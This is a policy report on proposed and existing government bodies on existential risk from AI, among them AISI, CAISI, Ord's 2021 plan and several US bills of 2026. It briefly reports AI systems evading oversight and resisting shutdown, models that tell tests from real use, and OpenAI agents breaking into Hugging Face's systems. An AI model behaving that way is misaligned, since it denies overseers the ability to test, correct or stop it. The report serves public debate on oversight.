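# Government Advisory Bodies on Existential Risk from AI: The Proposals and Their Record

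## What would a standing government body on existential risk from AI do?

A standing government body on existential risk from AI would be a public organisation, with permanent staff and no end date, that monitors the progress of artificial intelligence (AI), judges how likely and how severe a catastrophe is, and advises the government on what to do about it. In the simplest version the body is only advisory, so its staff can investigate and recommend but cannot order anyone to act. Some governments already have organisations that do part of this work. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. Both test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

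### The risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be catastrophic, while one that left no survivors would be existential, as would people permanently losing the power to run their own affairs. In practice the two kinds of risk overlap heavily. Testing can show whether an AI model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, but not whether a resulting outbreak would kill a million people or everyone. A body with "existential risk" in its title would therefore spend much of its time on the same measurements as a body concerned only with catastrophic risk.

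The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. Worries about mass death or extinction mostly concern malicious use and malfunctions.

Malicious use includes asking a model for help with a biological weapon, or with an attack on the computers that run hospitals and power stations. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This part of the evidence on biological weapons is weaker than a demonstration, but it is not reassuring. The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger, because the companies'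 own security analyses indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations.

Loss of control is the malfunction that matters most here. AI systems would operate outside anyone's control, and this could cause harm that nobody intended. According to the summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, control could be lost if AI systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down.

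Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Its main danger is that it could bring the other harms sooner. If each generation of models could design the next in weeks, testers and legislators who need months would always be examining a model that was out of date. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically before 2030 because AI speeds up AI research. They can equally imagine progress slowing or continuing at its present pace.

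Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, their opinions on loss of control range from "implausible" to a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity within 30 years, a figure cited in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* in September 2026. In the same month Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. These are personal judgements, because nobody can compute a frequency for an event that has never happened. A standing body could not settle the number either, but it could work on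 the more tractable underlying questions of what this year's models can do and whether their safeguards hold.

### Five functions

The work of such a body divides into forecasting, technical testing, policy analysis, warning, and checking whether anyone followed the earlier advice.

Forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the coming years and when a dangerous ability might arrive. The closest thing to a forecast that the AI Security Institute has published is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws trends from two years of the institute's own tests. Turning those trends into a forecast would also require an argument that they will continue.

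In technical testing, staff set a model tasks, such as finding flaws in a piece of software, and record what it can do and whether its safeguards can stop it. Pre-deployment testing does the most good because the developer can still change the model or hold it back. In October 2026, for example, AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Such tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

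Policy analysts work out what a government could do about a finding, at what cost and under which law. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group he announced in October 2026, is meant to do this work by examining the risks and opportunities of AI and recommending a federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Analysts constantly face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

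A standing body would warn people in power when the situation changes. AISI's directors did this on 29 November 2026 in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months. Burnham repeated their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Advisers should state their doubts when they give a warning, because if they hide them to get attention, they will have less credibility the next time.

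One easily forgotten task for a standing body is to check, after a year, whether the ministry did what it had agreed to do. Parliamentary committees do something similar. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one committee asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament's website, what they had done about the incident and whether they still thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were sufficient. Such checks only work when a promise is specific enough for an auditor to tell whether it has been broken. When the British government announced new AI protections in October 2026, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that ministers had only undertaken to consider, explore and look at things, with no timetable and no obligation on developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*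 reported.

### Five forms

Governments could give these functions to different kinds of organisation. Both AISI and CAISI are technical institutes inside a ministry. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it among advisory bodies. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Early institutes of this type concentrated on research, standards and international cooperation and had very little regulatory authority, according to *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024), which summarises a comparison by Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest. Their place in government still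 gave them some leverage over reluctant companies.

An office that serves a legislature does similar studies for legislators instead of ministers, so it can examine the government's plans without the government's permission. The US Congress had such an office for technology in general, the Office of Technology Assessment, until 1995.

A time-limited commission can move fast, but it closes after it reports, so it cannot follow what happens to its recommendations. The Super Intelligence Force, for example, has 120 days, although the president may extend its work or hand it to another body.

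International scientific panels pool evidence for many governments. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no policy recommendations. Leaving them out makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to support the same text, but it also leaves the policy analysis to others.

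The last form is the regulator, a body with the legal power to give orders. The EU AI Office is the usual example. Iyer notes that Araujo and colleagues left it out of their first wave of safety institutes because its mandate under the EU's AI Act is much broader and stronger than the institutes'.

| Form | Who appoints its leaders | How long it lasts | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute inside a ministry | A minister or senior officials | No end date, but ministers can close it unless a statute protects it | Normally nothing; companies share models by agreement |
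| Office serving a legislature | The legislature, often through a board of members | As long as the legislature pays for it | Normally nothing itself; the committees it serves may be able to summon witnesses |
| Time-limited commission | A president, a minister or the legislature | Months or a few years | Evidence, if its founding law allows; no action |
| International scientific panel | Participating governments or an international organisation | As long as governments renew its mandate | Nothing |
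| Regulator | The government, sometimes with the legislature's consent | No end date; a statute sets its powers | Information, tests, changes to a product, a halt to its release, or fines, as the statute allows |

Appointment rules matter because they affect how easily a government can remove the body's leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director four days into his tenure, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A statute can make such removals harder, for instance by setting fixed terms that end in different years.

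### Advising and regulating

Developers are legally required to comply with a regulator but not with an adviser. If a developer ignores an adviser's advice, the adviser can repeat it, publish it if the government permits, or complain to a minister.

Proposals often blur this line, partly by using terms loosely. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn AISI into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards, and describes this as a move "from advisory to statutory body". But a body can be both advisory and statutory. It is statutory when an act of the legislature sets its existence, duties and powers, so that a minister or president alone cannot abolish it. Parliament could give AISI that protection and still leave it with no power except to advise. ControlAI's design for the United States, by contrast, is plainly a regulator. It is a panel of commissioners with staggered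 terms, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm, with seats split almost evenly between the parties.

A better reason for the mixture is that both kinds of body need the same testers. The Associated Press compares CAISI with America's road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. Many people would like AI oversight to grow in the same way. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would begin as an adviser, with companies voluntarily submitting models 30 days before a broad release. Once the assessment had proved itself, he would make a pass compulsory for any frontier model on the American market, according to SiliconANGLE. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe AI models,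 according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Some designs fall between advice and regulation. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to retain a licensed auditor but, as Transformer explains, would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate in September 2026 for binding, enforceable standards set by government and mandatory independent audits, which an advisory body could not impose.

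### One finding, two bodies

Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can guide a moderately skilled attacker through shutting down a regional power grid. This scenario is plausible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, The Straits Times reported.

An advisory body can test a model only if the developer agrees to share it. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in September 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. When testers do have access, they record what the model did and under what conditions, because a model that succeeds in a laboratory, with explicit instructions and ready-made access, may fail against a live grid. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack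 capability, warns AI Safety Institute* noted that AISI attached a caveat of this kind to its test of an earlier Anthropic model. After testing, the body can only send its result to the minister and to the developer, who may strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or do neither.

Others decide what happens after that. The minister can warn the grid's operators, much as two British ministers wrote to business leaders soon after that test (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*), but a letter obliges nobody to fix anything. The minister can also ask the developer to wait. Or the government can use a legal power meant for some other purpose, as the US Commerce Department did in 2026 when it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Even when drastic action like this follows a test, the test may not have caused it. CAISI seems to have run its own tests days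 before the block, but Transformer concludes that they had little influence and that the decision resulted from a contest among people close to the president. Axios reports that Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks, with no established rules, to get its models released.

A regulator backed by a licensing law would start from a stronger position, because the developer would have to submit the model before release. Given the same finding, officials could order the company to hold the model back until it passes, or to block requests that concern grid controls, and could fine the company for disobeying. They would not need the company's goodwill or, if the statute makes them independent, the minister's approval.

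Regulators' power is limited too. The statute defines which models and dangers it covers, and the developer can ask a court whether it covers this model. An AI regulator would not normally have any say over how well the electricity company defends its network. National borders limit regulators more, particularly in Britain, which is home to none of the major developers. A British regulator could keep the model off the British market, but it could not stop a Californian company from training it or an attacker abroad from using it against a British grid. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, an order to withdraw the model will not remove the copies that people have downloaded.

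## Who has called for a national body, and what did each call ask for?

Most people who have called for a national body wanted one with a broader remit or more power than an adviser on AI. In 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers in Britain and New Zealand asked for small offices to monitor all extreme risks, including AI. By 2026, American legislators were asking for bodies that deal only with AI, and several wanted these bodies to have the power to stop a company's work. Governments have adopted hardly any of these plans as proposed.

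### Britain after Covid-19

Toby Ord's *Three lines of defence* was the most detailed of the early proposals. Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, submitted it as evidence to a House of Lords committee on risk planning. Drawing on work by two Cambridge researchers, Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, he argued that Covid-19 had exposed a general weakness. British planners had prepared for influenza but had no plan for a lockdown, and the government's latest public risk register gave a possible death toll of up to 100 for new infectious diseases. Ord warned that if the government now prepared only for another pandemic, it would be just as unready for a different kind of disaster. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, with AI as the largest single contributor, though he called his figures rough personal estimates.

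He took the name and structure of his plan from finance, where managers handle the risks of their own business, a separate risk office checks on them, and independent auditors check on everyone. In government, eight new units of two to six civil servants would fill the managers' role within departments. The AI unit, in what was then the business department, would track progress in AI research and bring technical experts into government. It would cost £260,000 a year and have three staff: a head, an official to coordinate with the central risk office, and another to coordinate with the rest of the department.

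That is a very small unit for the risk that worried Ord most. He put the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at one in ten, compared with one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Yet he proposed six staff and about twice the money for the biological unit. Perhaps officials in 2021 had more concrete things to do about biology, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

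A senior official with a staff of ten would oversee the units. In the evidence to the Lords, this official was a Deputy National Security Adviser. A later version, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021), replaced the post with a Chief Risk Officer, who could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response. The officer would report both to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, and to a committee led by an outsider. Chief risk officers in companies have a similar double reporting line, and Ord thought much of their authority comes from it.

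The outsider would head a National Extreme Risks Institute, which would have 13 staff and be legally separate from the government. It would audit the government's preparations and advise the risk officer, but it could not order anyone to act. Ord priced the whole structure at £4.12 million a year, plus £4.14 million for the first round of improvements, and he told the Lords that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million. The institute could also raise its own funds, which would protect it from a minister who wanted to cut its budget but would mean it had to keep its donors satisfied.

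In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, which Ord wrote with Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther. UnHerd (2021) reported that it covered disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, and described engineered pathogens and AI as the two most likely causes. *Future Proof* made costed recommendations on AI, biosecurity, research and the government's handling of risk, so it was closer to a programme for several departments than a design for one body.

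The Lords committee came close to Ord's position. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a joint statement by Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the committee called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience and a Government Chief Risk Officer. It also criticised the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential ranking of threats, for neglecting dangers that were unlikely to occur within two years. This criticism matters for AI because officials who look only two years ahead will leave out a catastrophe they expect in ten, even if the work to prevent it has to start now.

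The government agreed with much of the diagnosis. In its first National AI Strategy, in 2021, it said it took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously, and Ord and his co-signatories reported that officials across Whitehall were already exploring the three-lines model. In its Resilience Framework of December 2022, the government promised a Head of Resilience, an official inside the Cabinet Office, but it did not go on to create an independent institute for extreme risks.

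When ministers founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, they gave it £100 million in initial funding, nearly 400 times the yearly cost of Ord's AI unit. The institute hired people who could test models themselves, whereas Ord's three officials could only have advised ministers that someone should run such tests.

### A commissioner for New Zealand

Matt Boyd, who runs a research company, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health, wanted an office that answers to Parliament instead of to ministers. Their paper *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (2021) criticized New Zealand's national disaster strategy for concentrating on natural hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis. The government also kept secret its register of apparently 42 national risks, so outside experts could not point out what was missing.

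Boyd and Wilson compared eight options for where to place the work. The risk team in the prime minister's department was close to power, but a prime minister could use it for political ends. A Ministry for the Future could gather many experts in one place, but they might soften their advice to suit their minister. Such work had already proved fragile in the chief science adviser's office, where a series of reports on risk stopped when the adviser's term ended and the government changed. That adviser, Peter Gluckman, preferred to give the job to the Auditor-General. Boyd and Wilson accepted that the Auditor-General was independent but feared that extreme risks would get too little attention among the office's other duties.

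Boyd and Wilson settled on a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, modelled on New Zealand's existing commissioner for the environment. The commissioner would rank the risks, publish the ranking for others to criticise, and recommend what to do. AI would be one subject among many, including nuclear winter and volcanic eruptions. They wanted the office to be well resourced but did not name a sum.

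They acknowledged that governments could ignore the commissioner, as seemed to have happened at times with the environment commissioner. So they suggested pairing the office with a parliamentary select committee and writing its funding and reporting duties into law. They cited the Public Health Advisory Committee, which an unsupportive government had made powerless even though it worked inside government.

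Boyd and Wilson also tried to answer the objection that New Zealand is too small to affect global risks. They argued that it should concentrate on threats that could start there and on those it is unusually well placed to survive. As a remote island nation with plenty of food, it has a good chance of getting through a pandemic or a nuclear winter. The argument is much weaker for AI, because distance does not keep out software and the frontier developers are elsewhere. There is no sign that New Zealand's Parliament has taken up their proposal.

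### From a licensing agency to “CAISI+”

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 had already required existing US departments to assess extreme risks in general, and the US proposals dealt mostly with AI alone. Gladstone AI, a consulting firm that the State Department had hired to study the national security risks of advanced AI, proposed a new federal regulatory agency in early 2024. Its plan was for the agency to license the training of any model that needed more than a set amount of computing power to train. The firm's report opened with a disclaimer that it did not reflect the government's views, and Congress did not create the agency.

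The proposal closest to a standing adviser on catastrophic risk from AI is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by a fellow in a part-time training programme. It proposes expanding CAISI, which had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, into a “CAISI+”. The new centre would have 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, after $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. Congress would authorise it for five years, with an outside review after three, and then make its main functions permanent.

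Much of the setup money would pay for a secure computing facility. Some tests require a model's weights, and a government that holds the weights of a frontier model becomes a target for foreign spies. The memo therefore proposed a site with no connection to outside networks, protected against attack by other states. It could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 specialised chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Without such a facility, the centre could not safely hold models, and the government would learn much less from its tests.

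The plan would also give the centre's director unusual access to top officials. By law, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions. The director could put an assessment into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call an emergency meeting of senior officials, so within hours a warning would reach people who could act on it.

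However, the emergency line's usefulness would depend on what the director knew. The centre would begin with CAISI's voluntary agreements, so a developer could still withhold the model that mattered most. The memo acknowledges this problem and asks the White House to study whether the centre needs a legal right to test models or the power to demand documents. Studying the question first makes the plan easier to pass, but the centre would have to rely on voluntary access in the meantime.

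Part of the idea reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for three fiscal years, 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times CAISI's earlier budget and within the memo's range, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The centre's guidelines and standards would be voluntary. Others had also been urging Congress to write CAISI into law, so the memo deserves little credit for the draft.

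### The bills and letters of 2026

Obernolte and Trahan, with four other sponsors, went further in July when they introduced the Frontier Act. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies' practices. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an “imminent catastrophic risk”, and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The office would combine expertise with power, but the decision to use that power would rest with a member of the president's cabinet, so a president who thinks the danger is imaginary could make sure it is never used.

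That is a real possibility. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a “hoax”, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. When WLRN reviewed the bills in mid-September, the House had one week left in session before the midterm elections.

Even so, proposals multiplied that month, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and a departing Anthropic researcher had warned that the labs were building systems they would not be able to control. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) called for a federal agency like those that oversee nuclear power and aircraft. Before releasing a model, developers would need a certificate of containment covering emergency shutdown and a requirement for human permission before a system rewrites itself. Releasing a model without one would be a crime. Khanna made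 the proposal in a five-point social media post, which gave no size or budget for the agency. The agency would also have a harder job than the regulators it is based on, because aviation inspectors can draw on decades of crashes and near misses, while nobody has comparable experience of how containment of an advanced AI system fails.

Other members of Congress wanted to reorganise Congress itself. On 9 September Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar request two weeks later. Luján's reasoning, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), was largely about jurisdiction, since AI touches national security, energy, biotechnology, finance and much else, and a different committee oversees each. His committee would hold hearings, coordinate the others' work and recommend policy. He thought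 task forces and working groups had taught legislators about AI but could not replace a standing institution that builds up expertise. His letter did not propose a membership or define the committee's jurisdiction.

Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* noted that earlier working groups and new committees had failed to advance AI bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. That record gives some reason to doubt that Luján's permanent committee would do better. The earlier groups may have failed partly because they were temporary, but they also failed because legislators disagreed about what to restrict, and a permanent committee would face the same disagreement. House Democrats were considering a select committee of their own if they won the midterm elections.

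One proposal from that month, Max Moran's *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), uses the words “think tank” for the Office of Technology Assessment, which Moran wanted Congress to rebuild. Moran was writing for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the executive branch. His main concern was that legislators depend on the industry for their information. Six of the largest technology companies together employ more than 350 lobbyists, or two for every three members of Congress. A new office would give members their own source of analysis on AI and every other technology. It would only advise, and Moran's case for it doesn't depend on AI being an existential risk.

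In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a single independent body to oversee AI, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee objected that regulators cannot test a system before release or stop it. It wanted the new body to have the power to set codes of practice and impose sanctions, whereas others have suggested giving AISI a statutory footing. The body would cover all kinds of harm to human rights, including manipulative techniques and the misuse of biometric data, so catastrophic risk would be only part of its work.

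Prime Minister Burnham took a smaller step on 30 November, when he announced a new AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Ministers can use the committee to act quickly on AISI's warnings. But its members are politicians, who will still rely on AISI or someone else for an independent assessment, and a future prime minister can abolish it at will.

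The most drastic American proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in late September. Their bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Development of the most advanced systems would pause until the department had written safety rules, and later systems would need its approval before deployment. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

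Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. People who agree with him will think even a very large new department is worth the money. The bill's definition would be hard to apply, because officials would have to judge whether a system could disempower humanity before anyone had built it, and would need far better tests than exist today. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

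Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposed a step that Congress could agree to without first settling these arguments. In October Baird, a former senior adviser at the Commerce Department under President Biden, asked Congress to create a commission of legislators, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and representatives of the public interest. The commission would have six months to produce a first report. She wanted the report to cover what the government can do and what it should be able to do, what developers owe the public and how to enforce those obligations, who must share information with whom, and which international agreements are most urgent, above all with China. She also wanted Congress to act on some measures without waiting for the report, including independent reviewers inside the companies.

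Baird's best precedent for speed is a private task force rather than a commission. After the attacks of September 2001, the Markle Foundation, which she then led, convened a task force that within six months produced a blueprint for sharing intelligence. The official 9/11 Commission took up its ideas over the following 20 months, and Congress then made them law. If AI followed the same timetable, a commission that began work at the end of 2026 would lead to legislation in 2029. Baird fairly answers that agencies had started to follow the task force's advice before Congress acted. But those agencies were free to do so, while any action by AI companies would be voluntary until a law passed.

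In November the Center for American Progress, the Democratic-leaning think tank where Baird is a senior fellow, proposed a joint select committee with members from both houses of Congress. It was concerned about automated AI research as a path to recursive self-improvement. The center's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* treats this threat as too urgent for Congress to wait. Unlike Baird's commission, a committee of legislators would not need to persuade Congress to listen to outsiders, but its members would have to acquire the technical knowledge.

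Congress had not settled on a direction by the middle of November. In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026), Daniel Castro described two possible alliances. One would join progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to slow AI development and curb the big technology companies. The other would join more pragmatic members of both parties who want to strengthen American leadership in AI and speed up its use. The Sanders–Casar bill fits the first. A body that only tests and advises could suit either alliance, since both need to know what the models can do.

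The table compares the national proposals. It leaves out *Future Proof*, which proposed a wider programme, and the call by The Ethics Centre in Australia for an intergovernmental panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel.

| Proposal | Permanent? | Only advises? | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's three lines of defence (UK, 2021) | Yes | The institute only advises; the risk officer could hold ministers to account | All extreme risks |
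| House of Lords committee's risk office (UK, 2021) | Yes | No, it would lead the government's own preparations | All extreme risks |
| Boyd and Wilson's commissioner (New Zealand, 2021) | Yes | Yes | All extreme risks |
| Gladstone AI's agency (US, 2024) | Yes | No, it would license developers | AI |
| Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ (US, 2025) | Five years, then permanent | Yes at first; further powers need study | AI |
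| Frontier Act's under secretary (US, 2026) | Yes | No, the office licenses assessors and the commerce secretary can halt development | AI |
| Khanna's agency (US, 2026) | Yes | No, it would certify models | AI |
| Select committees of Congress (US, 2026) | Depends on Congress | Yes, though members can write bills | AI |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights' oversight body (UK, 2026) | Yes | No, it could impose sanctions | AI, including lesser harms |
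| Moran's new Office of Technology Assessment (US, 2026) | Yes | Yes | All technology |
| Sanders–Casar department (US, 2026) | Yes | No, it would approve models | AI |
| Baird's commission (US, 2026) | No, first report in six months | Yes | AI |

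## Why make it permanent and put it inside government, and what speaks against it?

The case for a standing body inside government rests on four claims. Elected governments neglect rare and distant harms. AI companies know much more about their models than the state does. Expertise takes years to build, and a commission's experts disperse when it closes. Only a government can see classified intelligence and company secrets together. The evidence is good for the companies' knowledge advantage, patchy for political neglect and the slow growth of expertise, and thin for the claim about secrets, which is the only one that specifically favours placing the body inside government. The others would support a permanent institute anywhere.

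### Political neglect

The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the House of Lords committee that wrote *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that governments neglect such risks because any one disaster is unlikely to strike during their term, which leaves them no incentive to prepare for it. Voters may also think the money wasted if nothing happens. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it is testimony, not a study of how governments spend.

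Britain's pandemic preparations fit this account. In 2016 officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, a lecturer in disaster management who took part, told the committee that there was a "lack of will" to apply the lessons while the EU referendum and Brexit competed for attention. In 2018 the government published a 48-page biological security strategy with one page on implementation, and it had implemented very little of it when Covid-19 emerged.

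This history is also an argument against creating another adviser. Ministers already ranked a pandemic among the gravest threats, and they had the findings from Cygnus. A body that could only write to them in private would have added little. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, therefore wanted an independent body with statutory powers. Witnesses hoped it would keep the subject in the news and hold ministers to account every year for what they had done about its recommendations. But if the body were inside government, its budget would depend on the same ministers who neglect rare disasters.

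### Knowledge, time and secrets

Few people dispute that the companies are ahead of government. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), drawing on the survey by Bengio and colleagues, reports that policymakers see little of how companies identify and manage risks in practice. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but nobody has the evidence to say whether the frameworks reduce risk. A government without its own testers has to rely on what the companies tell it.

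Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, is more concerned with how long it takes to develop good ideas. His model is the RAND Corporation, which became an independent non-profit in 1948. Over about fifteen years, RAND and affiliated researchers worked out the basic ideas of nuclear strategy, such as second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack). Wallsten thinks these ideas made later arms control possible. He admits that the ideas might have emerged without RAND, and that its analysts' faith in rational behaviour led to serious mistakes in Vietnam.

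One success is weak evidence when we can't know what would have happened otherwise. RAND was also outside the government, so its record supports patience and stable funding more than a place in a ministry. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will accelerate before 2030. If it does, fifteen years is too long to wait, and a new body would have to be useful while it was still learning.

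The claim about secrets is only partly right. It is probably easier to bring classified material and company secrets together inside government, but nobody has shown that it is impossible elsewhere. The Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of public bodies that checks parts of Britain's national risk assessment, told the House of Lords committee that it could not review all the classified material because some of its agencies lacked the necessary clearance. These agencies were already part of the state, so being inside government was not enough to give them access. A government can also clear a university researcher, and a company can share its secrets with a private tester under contract.

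Secrecy also has drawbacks, as Boyd and Wilson argued about New Zealand's register. The Lords committee read one of the two classified versions of the British assessment and concluded that much of it should be public.

### Why risk registers miss AI

A sceptic could reply that governments already have a tool for rare disasters, the national risk register. Other countries admired Britain's before Covid-19. According to the committee's 2021 account, every two years each department looked for dangers in its own field. For each one it wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which it judged to fall somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials then scored the scenario from one to five for both impact and likelihood within the next two years. Each extra point meant a tenfold increase. The 2019 assessment placed about 130 risks on the resulting grid.

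The two-year window makes a persistent danger look small. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year has a 2 per cent chance of happening within two years, but an 18 per cent chance within twenty. The gap is wider if the yearly chance is rising. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Martin Rees said the chance was surely rising for engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, whose secretariat oversaw the assessment, defended the short window because longer forecasts are more uncertain. That is true, but a more precise two-year forecast is little use for dangers that arrive later.

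If officials always plan for a reasonable worst case, which is milder than the worst possible one, they will never plan for human extinction. The choice of scenario also matters a great deal for lesser disasters. The 2017 public register allowed for 20,000 to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only up to 100 from a new infectious disease such as a coronavirus. By the time Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chairman, addressed the House of Lords in January 2023, some 211,000 people had died from Covid-19. That is within the range for influenza, so planners would have been much closer if they had prepared for a given number of deaths from any virus. Three past and present chief scientific advisers told the committee that officials should consider several scenarios for each risk.

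Likelihood is the hardest part to get right. Officials have no useful statistics for a new kind of attack or a technology without a track record. The committee found that their estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, at least one point on the five-point scale, and warned that the grid could create false confidence. A House of Commons committee had also objected to the assumption that officials can reliably predict the probability of a threat, according to Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment ‘flawed’*.

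AI does badly on every count. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that experts' timelines for advanced AI differ by orders of magnitude. They add that the British assessment leaves out any risk with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, although their sources for this rule date from 2018 and 2021, so it may have changed. The government also classes AI as a chronic risk, which builds up slowly, rather than as an emergency that could begin suddenly.

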